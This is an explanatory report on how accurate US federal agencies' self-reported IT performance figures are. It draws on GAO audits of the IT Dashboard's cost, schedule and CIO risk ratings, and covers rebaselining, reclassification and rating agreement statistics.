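# How trustworthy are agencies' self-reported technology performance figures?

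## What do agencies report about their own technology, and who checks it?

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT). Most of the money keeps existing systems running, such as those that handle tax filings, census surveys and veterans' health records. The rest buys upgrades and new systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, has reported for decades that federal IT projects too frequently fail, overrun their budgets or finish late. GAO has included IT management on its list of high-risk government activities since 2015 (*High-Risk Series*, 2025).

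Agencies must report whether their projects are on budget, how risky the projects are, how much money they have saved, how many data centers they run and where they use artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all of these are self-reported figures, meaning numbers, ratings or statements that an agency produces about its own technology.

### The offices involved

An agency's chief information officer (CIO) is responsible for its technology and sends figures to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies what to report. The Federal CIO, who sets IT policy across government, works in OMB. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, runs the software that collects the figures.

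Inspectors general, GAO and Congress can also check what agencies report. Each large agency has an inspector general, an auditor and investigator who works inside the agency but should be independent of its management. GAO audits across agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. As of January 2025, agencies and OMB had not yet carried out 463 of the 1,881 IT management recommendations GAO had made since 2010. Congress can hold hearings, pass laws and withhold money. Since 2015 it has also issued scorecards on how well agencies follow IT law, according to GAO testimony that GovForum (2026) reposted.

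These checkers are weaker than they were two years ago. President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study covered in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). Representative Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wants the incoming House majority to revive the congressional scorecards (Wakeman, 2026, *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot*).

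### From watch lists to AI inventories

This reporting began with the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996. The act required major agencies to have CIOs, made agency heads responsible for managing IT investments, and required OMB to track the risks and results of large investments and report the benefits to Congress.

GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012) describes two lists that OMB set up to help carry out this duty. The Management Watch List of 2003 covered important projects with weaknesses in security, management, performance measures or their case for funding. The High-Risk List of August 2005 covered projects that agencies themselves, with OMB's input, had chosen for special attention. It is separate from GAO's own high-risk list, which covers whole areas of government. In 2006 GAO recommended a single list of risky projects and their deficiencies, for use in reporting to Congress.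 OMB then began to publish aggregate data from the Watch List, and from 2007 to 2009 the President's budget gave the number of projects that needed management attention.

In June 2009 OMB replaced both lists with the Federal IT Dashboard, a public website showing cost, schedule and risk ratings for major IT investments. A major investment is one that needs special management attention, for instance because it is expensive or central to the agency's mission. In 2012 the site covered more than 700 of them, worth about $40 billion of an estimated $80 billion in yearly IT spending, so about half the spending had no detailed ratings there. OMB presented the data as near-real-time. It also dropped the trend summary from the budget, so readers had to work out for themselves whether risk was rising or falling. From January 2010 OMB used the ratings to help choose projects for TechStats, face-to-face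 reviews of the evidence on a troubled investment, meant to fix or stop it.

Congress put much of this into law in December 2014 with the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA). Its requirements fall into seven areas and apply to 24 agencies, though only in part to the Department of Defense. The ones that matter most for self-reported figures are these:

- An agency's CIO must have a significant role in its decisions on IT planning, budgets and spending.
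- OMB must publish a list of every major IT investment, with data on cost, schedule and performance, and agency CIOs must categorize those investments by risk. The Dashboard has served this purpose.
- OMB and each agency must review the agency's whole IT portfolio every year, and OMB must report the savings to Congress every quarter.
- When a major investment has carried a high-risk rating for four quarters in a row, the agency must review it in consultation with the Federal CIO. If the rating is still high a year after the review, OMB must refuse new development money until the agency CIO determines that the causes are under control. Defense is exempt from this funding rule.

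Under the last rule, a project rated red can lose its funding, and the official who decides the rating works for the agency that wants the money. The rule has had little force so far. GAO examined three of OMB's high-risk duties for *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) and found that OMB was meeting none of them. OMB has also stopped holding the yearly portfolio reviews, citing a lack of resources, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments*.

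Agencies report separately on AI. Under a December 2020 executive order, they began to compile AI use case inventories, which are yearly lists of how they use or plan to use AI. OMB has since defined a category of high-impact AI, meaning uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must apply extra safeguards to these uses and report on them.

In April 2026, then Federal CIO Barbaccia wrote in *Open Letter to the American Taxpayer* that OMB would retire the Dashboard, which was supposed to give a credible view of federal IT but "does not fully deliver on that promise today". Agencies would report only the data that the law requires, he wrote. The old data remain online, but by October OMB had given no date for the replacement. In the meantime, OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) had agency CIOs email six monthly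 reports on their IT contracts, with the last due in October unless OMB chose to continue.

### How a figure reaches the public

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Capital Planning and Investment Control Procedures* (2024) describes how the agency reports on its major projects. Project staff fill in OMB's business-case form using a question-by-question guide. The senior information official of their program office reviews and approves the paperwork, and attests to the investment's status every month. EPA keeps the data in Folio, a GSA tool that feeds the Dashboard. The agency CIO certifies the data before they leave the agency.

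Agencies report on their technology through a set of form fields, which GSA's *BY 2026 IT Collect Submission Overview* (2024) defines. For each project, the agency enters a planned and a projected cost and completion date, then the actual ones once the work is finished. It also enters a red, yellow or green "self-assessment" of the project's health. For each major investment, it adds the CIO rating, from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), with a date and a comment. An agency that wants to change a planned cost or date must log a baseline change and pick a reason from a menu, such as that the current baseline "is no longer useful as a management tool".

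The Dashboard software then calculates the variance, which is the gap between the planned cost or date and the actual or projected one, as a percentage of the plan. A project is green if its variance is under 10%, yellow from 10% up to 30%, and red at 30% or more. If a team planned to spend $20 million and now expects to spend $25 million, the variance is 25% and the project is yellow. If the agency then replaces the plan with a new one of $25 million, a step known as rebaselining, the variance drops to zero and the project turns green, even though its projected cost has not changed.

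Everyone who signs off on the number along this route works for EPA. OMB's analysts can comment on a submission, but they work from the agency's own account of the project. The route also takes time. Kristine Lam, a former analyst in the Office of the Federal CIO and former House oversight staffer, said in Federal News Network's *OMB to refresh the Federal IT Dashboard* (2026) that by the time the data appeared on the site, "it was dated and not always accurate".

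### Five kinds of figure

Agencies' figures come about in quite different ways, and how far an outsider can check one depends largely on which kind it is.

| Kind | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | Cost or schedule variance | Arithmetic on amounts and dates that the agency enters |
| Judged | CIO rating | An official's opinion, on a scale |
| Counted | Number of AI uses or data centers | A tally of things that fit a definition |
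| Estimated | Money saved, staff hours saved | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |
| Attested | "We tested this system before using it" | An official's word that the agency did something |

The agency supplies the inputs for computed figures, and one of them, the projected cost of an unfinished project, is an estimate. These figures look the most objective, and anyone with the inputs can redo the calculation, but that doesn't verify the inputs.

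Nobody can redo a figure based on judgment in the same way. OMB suggests six factors for the CIO rating: risk management, requirements, contractor oversight, past performance, staffing, and anything else the CIO thinks important. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) explains that OMB lets each CIO decide where one risk level ends and the next begins. Two conscientious CIOs could therefore rate the same project 3 and 4, which the Dashboard shows as yellow and green.

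Counts depend on how each agency defines what it is counting. If one agency lists a chatbot once and another lists it separately for every office that uses it, their totals will differ for the same activity. Estimates of savings have a more serious problem, because nobody can observe what an agency would have spent without the reform it credits with the saving. In 2024, GAO examined how agencies had derived the savings they reported from portfolio reviews and judged the data not reliable enough to use. In an attestation, an agency only affirms that it has met a requirement. If the attestation is published on its own, outsiders have almost nothing to check, because the test plans and results that would support it are in the agency's files.

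A single public rating can also mix calculation with judgment. On an archived IT Dashboard page from 2011, a dial shows an investment's overall rating, which combines computed cost and schedule ratings with the CIO's evaluation. A reader who saw only the dial could not tell whether a good score came from the cost and schedule ratings or from the CIO's opinion.

### Four ways a figure can fail

A reported figure may be wrong. GSA's form takes costs in millions of dollars, so typing 4 instead of 40 understates the cost by $36 million. An auditor can catch this by comparing the entry with the contract or the accounts.

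What agencies report may be incomplete. A GAO audit covered in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Cyber Data Metrics Failures in DoD IT Projects* found that five of 19 Defense programs failed to report the minimum set of performance measures. Those gaps were easy to see because a rule set how many measures to expect. A system missing from an AI inventory leaves no visible gap, so finding the omission takes another source that shows the system exists.

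A reported figure may have been correct when the agency entered it but since gone out of date. GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, covers 53 risk ratings, 21 of which agencies had not updated on the schedule set by their own procedures. A date beside the figure helps if readers look at it.

The last failure, and the hardest to see from outside, is that a figure can be accurate, complete and current but still not measure what its label says. OMB told agencies that the CIO rating should reflect the risk that an investment will miss its goals. In 2016 GAO found that seven agencies' rating processes did not focus on active risks, such as funding cuts or staff changes. Some agencies looked only at whether the project had complied with their risk management procedures. A project can follow every procedure and still be heading for failure, so a green rating based only on compliance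 does not show that the project is likely to meet its goals.

### What an auditor's finding is worth

Anyone who says a figure is wrong has to compare it with another measure, which is often a judgement too. For its 2016 review, GAO rated the risk of 95 investments using their risk documents, performance data, briefings to review boards and earlier audit reports, then compared its ratings with the CIOs'. GAO acknowledged that some of the disagreement came from the "inherent judgmental nature" of rating risk. Three of the 15 agencies replied that their ratings had been adequate. In 2026, Commerce and Defense disagreed with GAO's recommendations, and Homeland Security rejected the one about the accuracy of its rating, as Bracken (2026) reported in *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*.

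GAO's rating is therefore a second reading of the evidence, some of which is the agency's own paperwork. It still deserves more weight than the CIO's rating in most cases, because GAO has no project to defend and applies one published method to every agency. The CIO does have the advantage of knowing things about the project that nobody wrote down.

Auditors also depend on agencies to hand over their records. In September 2026 GAO finished an 18-month audit of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to modernize federal technology and cut costs. The audit examined whether six agencies had protected their systems and data while DOGE staff had access. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of them gave incomplete information and two did not engage. Two challenged GAO's authority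 to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concludes that Congress and the public lack assurance that the data were safe, but it does not find that they were unsafe. An agency can avoid a bad audit result by withholding its records, so a clean audit history is weak evidence for its figures unless the auditors saw those records.

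## How accurate were the cost and schedule figures on the IT Dashboard?

GAO published audits of the Dashboard's cost and schedule ratings in July 2010, March 2011 and November 2011. It found wrong ratings every time, though many of them made a project look worse than it was. Agencies could also keep an overrun off the Dashboard without entering a wrong number, by resetting the project's plan or by no longer counting the project as IT.

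### How the ratings worked

The Dashboard's color thresholds for variance, 10% and 30%, date from July 2010. The first version of the site, described in GAO's *Information Technology* (2010), rated an investment red on cost only at 40%. That version based schedule ratings on the average number of days late, with green for under 30 days and red for 90 or more, so a one-year project and a ten-year project both running 60 days late would have been rated yellow. GAO wrote in December 2013 that the thresholds had never changed, but the scales in its 2010 report contradict that.

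Both versions pooled results from an investment's whole life, so good early work could hide recent trouble. Suppose a team budgets $1 million for each piece of work, finishes the first 20 on budget, then overspends by 50% on the next two. It has spent $23 million against a plan of $22 million, a variance of only 4.5%, so the rating is still green.

The Dashboard's first version also based its cost ratings only on completed milestones. The Defense Department's aircraft landing system had last completed one in July 2008, so by April 2010 its cost rating was 645 days out of date. Agencies decided how many milestones to divide their work into. The landing system had 6, while an Energy Department management system had 314.

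### What the three audits found

GAO checked the ratings mainly against earned value data, which contractors report every month. The contractor gives each piece of planned work a budget and "earns" that amount by doing the work. A contractor that has spent $6 million on work budgeted at $5 million is 20% over budget. GAO worked out the rating each project should have had each month and compared it with the rating on the Dashboard.

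| Audit | Projects assessed | Months checked | Compared with | Wrong cost ratings | Wrong schedule ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 8 | July 2009 to January 2010 | Performance since the project began | 5 | 2 |
| March 2011 | 9 | June to August 2010 | Performance in the latest six months | 6 | 9 |
| November 2011 | 8 | October 2010 to March 2011 | Performance since the project began | 4 | 1 |

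The best-known error in the first audit involved a Justice Department project to build a shared radio network for its law enforcement agencies. The Dashboard showed a cost variance under 5% in every month from July 2009 through January 2010. GAO put the variance at 10% to 15% in December and January, which should have turned the rating yellow. As of April 2010 the project had completed none of its 19 milestones, so the formula had no finished work to measure. For four months, the site also showed a second Justice project, a financial system, as on schedule when it was at least 30 days late.

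The other two large errors the audit found made projects look worse than they were. The Dashboard showed an Agriculture Department financial system as yellow on cost for seven months when it should have been green. It showed a crop insurance system, also at Agriculture, as yellow or red on schedule for six months when it was on time. The remaining three cost errors were too small to change a color.

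Senator Tom Carper, who had asked for the audit, blamed the agencies, calling their inaccurate and outdated reporting "simply unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Data errors*. But GAO attributed the inaccuracies mainly to OMB's formula, which left out work in progress.

OMB changed the formula in July 2010 to count that work. GAO's next audit, *Information Technology* (2011), still found far more errors, partly because GAO now compared the ratings with each project's latest six months instead of its whole history. Most of the errors again made projects look worse than they were, but four of the nine schedule ratings made the project look better in at least one month. The most serious case was the Federal Aviation Administration's new air traffic control system. The Dashboard rated its schedule green for all three months, while GAO rated it red. The Dashboard showed one of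 the system's tasks as 21 days late when it was 256 days late, because the formula did not count the full delay until the task was finished.

The Transportation Department, which oversees the aviation agency, objected that GAO used only six months of results. OMB objected that earned value data cover only contractors' development work, while the Dashboard covers all of an investment's spending. GAO replied that it had chosen projects that were mostly development and had also read other records. Transportation's objection was reasonable, since a rating can be correct about a project's whole history and wrong about its last six months. But GAO's test was fair because OMB had promised near-real-time data.

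The evidence is weakest for the two Veterans Affairs (VA) health projects, which the Dashboard showed as red on cost and GAO judged green. VA did not use earned value, so GAO relied on the department's internal ratings, which are also self-reported. In 2013 GAO found errors in that internal system. For example, eight reviews of one of the two projects during 2012 had not affected its ratings.

In the third audit, four of eight cost ratings and seven of eight schedule ratings were accurate, and GAO found that every error made the project look worse than it was. For example, the State Department's new payroll system was rated yellow and then red on cost for six months when it should have been green, because State's software had failed to send the Dashboard data on one of the system's activities. In another case, an Interior Department team had marked unfinished work as complete. The agencies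 had already found and corrected every mistake.

### Did accuracy improve?

GAO concluded that accuracy had improved since 2010 and credited OMB's refined formulas, but the numbers only modestly support this. The first and third audits are the two to compare because both measured performance since the project began. Each covered a different set of eight projects. Wrong cost ratings fell from five in the first audit to four in the third, and wrong schedule ratings fell from two to one.

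The causes of error changed from one audit to the next. In GAO's first audit, the main cause was OMB's formula, which ignored current work. In the second, GAO still faulted the formula for all ten projects it had selected, because old results outweighed new ones, but seven of the ten had also submitted wrong data. The Social Security Administration, for example, reported start dates for work that had not begun, because its internal process always set the start date to the beginning of the fiscal year. Homeland Security submitted no data on a Coast Guard system for three months. By the third audit, missing, wrong or late submissions accounted for all the errors GAO found.

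Even a correct rating did not necessarily give warning of current problems. By July 2011, the schedule rating for Interior's financial management system reflected so much past work that current work would have had to slip by at least nine years to turn it yellow and more than 30 to turn it red. OMB at first rejected GAO's advice to give recent work more weight, arguing that agencies already updated the data monthly. In July 2011 it told agencies to break projects into segments of six months or less, and it later changed the calculations. The three audits therefore do not show how accurate the ratings were from 2012 on.

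The audits also don't establish an error rate for the roughly 800 investments on the site, because GAO chose large projects and left out some already known to be in trouble. For the second audit, it also looked for projects whose ratings seemed to conflict. GAO did not test the accounting systems behind the data, and in the first audit it could not tell whether the contractors' figures were too optimistic. If they were, some ratings that GAO counted as accurate were too favorable.

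### How a new plan erases an overrun

Even an accurate rating compares a project with its current plan, which the agency can replace. A new plan also hides part of any later overrun. Suppose a project planned at $10 million reaches $12.5 million, and the agency rebaselines it to that figure. The rating goes from yellow to green, although the cost hasn't changed. If the cost then climbs to $14 million, the Dashboard shows a 12% overrun and a yellow rating. Against the original plan, the project is 40% over and should be red.

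GAO's three audits were poorly suited to catching overruns hidden by resetting a project's plan, because earned value also measures progress against the current plan. In the third audit, a reset even helped create what GAO counted as an error. The General Services Administration rebaselined a property management system in November 2010, but the Dashboard kept the old plan until February 2011. GAO gave this mismatch as one of two reasons the system's cost rating was too harsh.

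Replacing a project's plan, or rebaselining, can be legitimate, for instance when Congress cuts the project's funding or the agency changes its goals. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) accepts this but warns that agencies can use rebaselining to mask overruns and delays. GAO surveyed the managers of 180 randomly chosen major projects, out of 778, and testified that agencies had rebaselined an estimated 48% of major projects. Of those, 51% had been rebaselined at least twice and about 11% at least four times. David Powner, who led GAO's IT audits, told senators that the numbers raised the question of "whether we're getting an accurate picture of performance", as Nextgov's *OMB needs larger role in IT project oversight, GAO says* (2008) reported.

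The Dashboard did not reliably show how often agencies rebaselined their projects. At first it counted every correction to a plan as a rebaseline, even a fixed typo. It listed four for Justice's radio project, whose managers reported one, and four for an Energy supercomputer whose managers reported none. GAO learned that OMB had designed the count this way to discourage agencies from altering their data. In June 2010 OMB set common rules for changing a plan, and agencies then had 30 days to update the site after approving a new plan.

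GAO had also asked 24 agencies to tighten their own policies, and lists 21 as having done so. One of them, the Social Security Administration, revised its policy in September 2011. Two years later, GAO found that the agency was still giving all its IT investments new milestones and a new baseline at the start of every fiscal year. Project reports for one of these investments, a $25 million-a-year program called Citizen Access Routing Enterprise, showed a schedule variance of zero. In a review, the agency's CIO described the same program as more than a year behind and unable to set a milestone date.

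This was the only one of the ten Social Security investments GAO examined that had such a conflict, but the practice could affect them all. A project that overran each year's plan by 9% would stay green, yet after five years it would cost 54% more than the original plan. The Social Security Administration agreed to change its process.

An agency can also revise a project's plan instead of reviewing the project. Agriculture had scheduled a TechStat review for a human resources system that had a red risk rating in January 2012. Department officials said they decided instead to change the system's cost and schedule commitments to better match its actual performance.

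### Projects that left the Dashboard

An agency could also remove a project from the Dashboard by no longer classifying it as IT. In its fiscal 2014 budget submission, the Energy Department reclassified several supercomputers as facilities. They accounted for $368 million, almost a quarter of the department's IT spending in fiscal 2012. One of them, Sequoia, was the world's most powerful computer as of June 2012, according to Energy. The department argued that the investments included laboratory buildings as well as machines.

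The Commerce Department removed its satellite ground systems from the IT Dashboard after a September 2012 directive from its deputy secretary. The systems made up $447 million, or 26%, of its IT spending. Commerce said it was moving oversight to a more appropriate level. One of them, the ground system for the Joint Polar Satellite System, had carried a red risk rating throughout 2012.

GAO objected that the Clinger-Cohen Act defines IT to include equipment used to store, process or transmit data, which plainly covers supercomputers and satellite ground systems. Commerce replied that its CIO still assessed the satellites every month, and Energy offered to work with OMB on another way to track its supercomputers. Neither response would make the data public again. An OMB staff member told GAO that OMB could not stop agencies from recategorizing investments.

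Justice's radio project also left the Dashboard after the department downgraded it from a major to a non-major investment in July 2012, although it was Justice's second-largest IT investment that year, at $87 million. Across the eight agencies GAO studied, the number of investments on the Dashboard fell from 332 in early 2011 to 244 in August 2013. Some of that drop is normal, since agencies add and drop investments in every budget. But because the set of projects was changing, a change in the share rated green may not reflect a change in performance.

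### Months without an update

OMB stopped updating the public site while the President's budget was in preparation, from September 2011 to March 2012 and again from September 2012 to April 2013, a total of 15 of the 24 months GAO examined. Agencies kept sending data, which they and OMB could see but Congress and the public could not. The public site showed an outdated rating for Justice's radio project for nine months after the department had downgraded it.

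OMB said that submissions during budget season contained confidential material about pending decisions, and that it could not easily separate this from the rest. GAO pointed out that the CIO ratings contained nothing on OMB's own list of confidential items and recommended publishing them year-round. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would look into whether that was practical.

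## Did the risk ratings match the risks?

The cost and schedule ratings mostly describe what has already happened to a project. The CIO rating should reflect what could still go wrong, such as a contractor quitting or Congress not providing money. GAO published audits of the CIO ratings in October 2012, December 2013, June 2016 and October 2026. In the last two, it calculated its own risk score for each investment, and where it disagreed with the CIO, it usually found more risk. The 2016 results are the most damaging, because a green CIO rating that year was almost no help in predicting how GAO would score the same project.

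### How a CIO makes a rating

The Dashboard shows a CIO rating of 1 or 2 as red, 3 as yellow, and 4 or 5 as green. For its 2016 audit, GAO looked at how 17 agencies set their ratings. OMB suggests six factors, with examples of each, and agencies can choose among them.

| Factor | Examples of what OMB suggests checking | Agencies using it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The risk log is current, and plans exist to reduce the risks | 16 |
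| Requirements management | Goals are clear and the scope is under control | 11 |
| Contractor oversight | The agency receives regular reports on cost and status | 14 |
| Historical performance | No large departures from planned cost and schedule | 17 |
| Human capital | Managers are qualified and few staff leave | 12 |
| Other | Anything else the CIO thinks will affect success | 15 |

OMB's examples for risk management mostly concern whether a project handles its risks in an orderly way. None covers how likely the risks are or how much damage they would do. VA followed the examples closely, checking that a project had a risk strategy, a current and complete risk log, a ranking of its risks, and plans to address them. Commerce, by contrast, reviewed at least the top three active risks of each investment. Defense considered how budget cuts might affect a base-wiring project through the following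 year.

Six agencies put the factors into a formula. At Homeland Security, requirements made up 30% of the score, staffing 22%, cost and schedule 22%, risk 17% and contractor oversight 9%. Treasury gave equal weight to four parts, one of which was the CIO's discretion. The formula at Health and Human Services (HHS) did not include risk until January 2016. The other 11 agencies relied on judgment, informed by performance figures, project documents and conversations with managers.

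Staff in the CIO's office usually draft the CIO's rating, and at Defense and Transportation the department's component organizations propose a rating for that office to review. Only three of the 17 agencies considered news coverage or reports by GAO and inspectors general. Only five considered changes to a project's baseline, so at most agencies a team that had erased an overrun by resetting its baseline could also get a favorable CIO rating.

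### The 2012 and 2013 audits

In October 2012 GAO reported on the ratings that six agencies had given between June 2009 and March 2012. All six had rated most of their investments low or moderately low risk, and Defense and the National Science Foundation had not rated any red. GAO found that Defense, unlike the other agencies, considered matters such as how likely OMB was to review the investment. OMB was using the ratings to help decide which projects to review, so Defense's expectation of a review could affect a rating that was meant to inform that decision. Defense agreed to bring its ratings into line with its own performance assessments and has since rated some investments red.

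The December 2013 audit covered eight agencies. As of August that year, their CIOs had rated 198 of 244 major investments green, 41 yellow and 5 red. Those counts alone don't show whether the ratings were accurate, since most of the projects may have been going well. GAO therefore checked whether the ratings of 80 of the investments were consistent with their risk, and judged 53 consistent, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. Two agencies had no inconsistent ratings. At the others, the reasons for inconsistency included late updates and the way agencies tracked performance, such as Social Security resetting its plans every year. VA did worst, with none of its ten investments properly reported, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026), a blog post that cites press coverage from the time.

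Two-thirds is a respectable share, but the test was lenient. It had a middle grade for ratings that were partly right, and it did not put all the agencies on one scale.

### How GAO rescored 95 projects

GAO built a common scale for its 2016 audit. It started with 107 investments that planned to spend at least 80% of their fiscal 2015 budget on development, then dropped 12, leaving 95 at 15 agencies. Four of the 12 were too new to have a risk register, a project's own list of risks, each scored for probability and impact. GAO compared the registers from March 2015 with the CIO ratings from April 2015, which should have reflected them. It used the April ratings because its work began that month, so the audit would have little influence on them.

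GAO then scored each investment in four steps:

1. It combined the probability and impact of every risk into an exposure level, from very low to very high. A risk with moderate probability and high impact, for example, has high exposure.
2. It gave each level a weight: 0 for very low, 1 for low, 3 for moderate, 9 for high and 27 for very high. The steep steps keep a crowd of small risks from canceling out a large one.
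3. It averaged the weights. An average below 3 is green, from 3 up to 9 is yellow, and 9 or more is red.
4. It lowered the result by one color if more than half of the investment's projects were red on cost and schedule, or if briefings or audit reports showed other serious problems.

In GAO's example, an investment has ten risks: five very low, one low, two moderate, one high and one very high. Their weights average 4.3, so the investment is rated yellow.

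The scale is strict, since an investment gets a yellow if all its risks are moderate or if it has one very high risk and eight negligible ones. The fourth step can only make a score worse, but it changed only nine of the 95 scores. One of those changes brought GAO into agreement with the CIO, so the step accounts for at most eight of the 60 cases in which GAO saw more risk than the CIO.

### What a green rating was worth

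GAO rated 22 investments the same as the CIOs did, 60 as riskier and 13 as less risky. Its report lists both color ratings for every investment, so readers can see how GAO rated the investments that CIOs gave each color.

| CIO rating | GAO green | GAO yellow | GAO red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

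*Own calculation from the April 2015 ratings and scores that GAO lists.*

Of the 61 investments that CIOs rated green, GAO scored 23 (38%) red. It also scored 38% of the full sample red (36 of 95). It scored 16% of each group green. A CIO's green rating therefore did not help predict whether GAO would score an investment red or green.

GAO scored only four of the 12 red-rated investments red, a slightly smaller share than among the green-rated ones. It scored none of the 12 green, but this is weak evidence that the red ratings were more useful, because GAO gave only 15 green scores in all. A dozen investments picked at random would have contained about two of those 15, and roughly one random dozen in nine would have contained none.

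Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, puts a number on this. It measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. If the CIOs and GAO had handed out their colors in these proportions but with no connection between them, they would have matched on about 24 investments, or 25.7%. They matched on 22, or 23.2%:

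κ = (0.232 − 0.257) / (1 − 0.257) ≈ −0.03

This version of kappa penalizes a green rating equally whether GAO scored the investment yellow or red. Weighting a two-color gap twice as heavily as a one-color gap gives a kappa of almost exactly zero. Defense might be distorting the result, since it supplied 25 of the 95 investments and 14 of the 23 that agencies rated green and GAO rated red, but without Defense kappa is still only −0.07.

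These numbers also show that GAO was not simply a harsher judge than the CIOs. A harsher judge would give worse scores across the board but would still tend to score the projects that CIOs rated red worse than those they rated green, which GAO did not do in 2015.

### Were the CIOs wrong, or the registers?

Kappa measures how well two sets of ratings agree, so it can't show which set is wrong. The registers are the agencies' own documents, and agency officials gave GAO reasons to distrust them. Several said that teams scored probability and impact inconsistently across investments. Homeland Security had rated an emergency communications project green, although the project's register listed two high-probability, high-impact risks that the team thought could make the investment fail. Officials replied that teams may inflate such scores to get management's attention. If some teams inflate scores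 and others don't, the registers cannot rank projects reliably, and even accurate CIO ratings would match them poorly.

Officials also argued that they had managed the risks before. Agriculture rated a computing project green although 21 of its 44 risks had high scores, saying that uncertain funding from partner agencies was a recurring concern it had always handled. Treasury rated a payment system green although 20 of its 26 risks had high scores, saying that the project was well run and had kept earlier risks from becoming problems. Social Security said that the changing requirements, complexity and staff losses listed for one of its systems were common to every investment.

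Some of this is reasonable, since a register may record the danger and leave out the manager's skill in dealing with it. But Social Security's answer doesn't justify a green rating. If every investment faces serious risks, fewer should be rated green. GAO replied that many of these ratings played down the severity of high risk scores, which in its experience often leads to overruns or failed projects.

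In other cases, the CIO plainly knew more than the register showed. Defense gave a red rating to Warfighter Information Network-Tactical Increment 2, part of the Army's battlefield communications network. GAO scored it yellow from the register alone, then changed the score to red after reading a briefing. The briefing showed that the program's cost growth had triggered a legal requirement to report to Congress and that Defense was restructuring the program and cutting its scope. GAO scored a GSA contracts system green, while GSA rated it yellow as a precaution because the agency was changing contractors and the CIO knew problems could develop.

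Other cautious ratings had little to do with risk. HHS rated a Medicaid system red partly because the team had not submitted required data. Interior rated a wildfire reporting system yellow because documents were missing. GAO also rated the wildfire system yellow, but for its cost and schedule variances, so matching ratings did not always mean that GAO and the CIO had found the same problem.

#### Late ratings and missing risks

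The case against the CIO ratings is stronger on timeliness, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of a risk. Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in April 2015. GAO's assessments matched only 5 of those 40, compared with 17 of the 55 that agencies had updated. Twenty-five of the 40 belonged to Defense, which updated its ratings twice a year. If GAO had used Defense's next update, from June, its matches with Defense's ratings would have risen from 4 to 10.

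Some agencies skipped updates when a public rating would have been most useful. EPA said a review of its system for tracking hazardous waste would not have been worthwhile because the system was in flux. Homeland Security did not update two ratings because the investments were going through TechStat reviews. It also reviewed red investments monthly, yellow ones quarterly and green ones only twice a year. That is a sensible use of staff time if the ratings are right, but it leaves undeserved green ratings uncorrected the longest.

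Outdated ratings explain only part of the gap, because GAO's assessments matched fewer than a third of even the 55 updated ratings. Another part comes from which information the agencies used. GAO's assessments matched the ratings for only 3 of the 23 investments at the seven agencies that did not consider active risks, and for 19 of the 72 at the other eight. Agencies that used formulas did no better than those that relied on judgment, with matches on 3 of 26 investments against 19 of 69. The groups are small and overlap, so these differences may not be reliable, but a formula does not guarantee a sound rating if its inputs leave out the risks.

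Finally, agencies used the same colors to mean different things. Defense's written process describes its major investments as "inherently high risk" and rates each one relative to that baseline. A green rating from Defense could therefore mean only that a project was no riskier than most other Defense projects. GAO scored 18 of Defense's 25 investments red, and Defense had rated five of them red. Defense may well have ranked its own projects sensibly, but the public site showed its colors beside other agencies' colors with no note that its scale was different.

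### Ten years later

GAO repeated the exercise with ratings from April 2025, again scoring investments from their risk documentation, and published the results in October 2026. The sample details come from Bureaucracy Times, a weaker source than GAO, but its figures match GAO's wherever both report one.

| | 2016 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ratings | April 2015 | April 2025 |
| Which investments | At least 80% of budget for development | At least $35 million planned for development |
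| Number | 95 at 15 agencies | 53 at 12 agencies |
| GAO matched the CIO | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
| GAO saw more risk | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
| GAO saw less risk | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |
| Late ratings | 40 not updated that month | 21 behind the agency's own schedule |

The match rate more than doubled from 2016 to 2026. Defense's weight in the 2016 sample does not explain the change, since GAO's ratings matched the agencies' for only 26% of non-Defense investments that year. The 2026 scale may have been finer, since the ratings that Bureaucracy Times lists suggest that GAO used all five levels. If a match required the same level and not just the same color, matching was harder in 2026 and the real improvement is larger than the table shows.

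Other differences make the improvement less certain. The two samples used different entry rules, so the 2026 projects may simply have been easier to rate. Match rates also depend on how many projects of each color there are. Suppose GAO and the CIOs each rated 70% of projects green, 20% yellow and 10% red, with no connection between their choices. They would still match 54% of the time. Unlike the 2015 cross-table, the 2026 match rate therefore cannot show whether a green rating was informative. The ratings probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

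The mismatches were no less one-sided in 2026 than in 2016. GAO saw more risk than the agencies did in 60 of the 73 mismatches in 2016 and in 24 of the 26 in 2026. If the mismatches came only from honest differences of judgment, agencies should have rated the risk higher than GAO more often.

According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO rated five investments as high risk that their agencies had rated medium or lower. One was Login.gov, the service people use to sign in to federal websites, which GSA rated medium. Another was Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast, which lets air traffic controllers track planes using signals the planes send out. In the 2016 audit, GAO had also scored that system red while Transportation rated it green.

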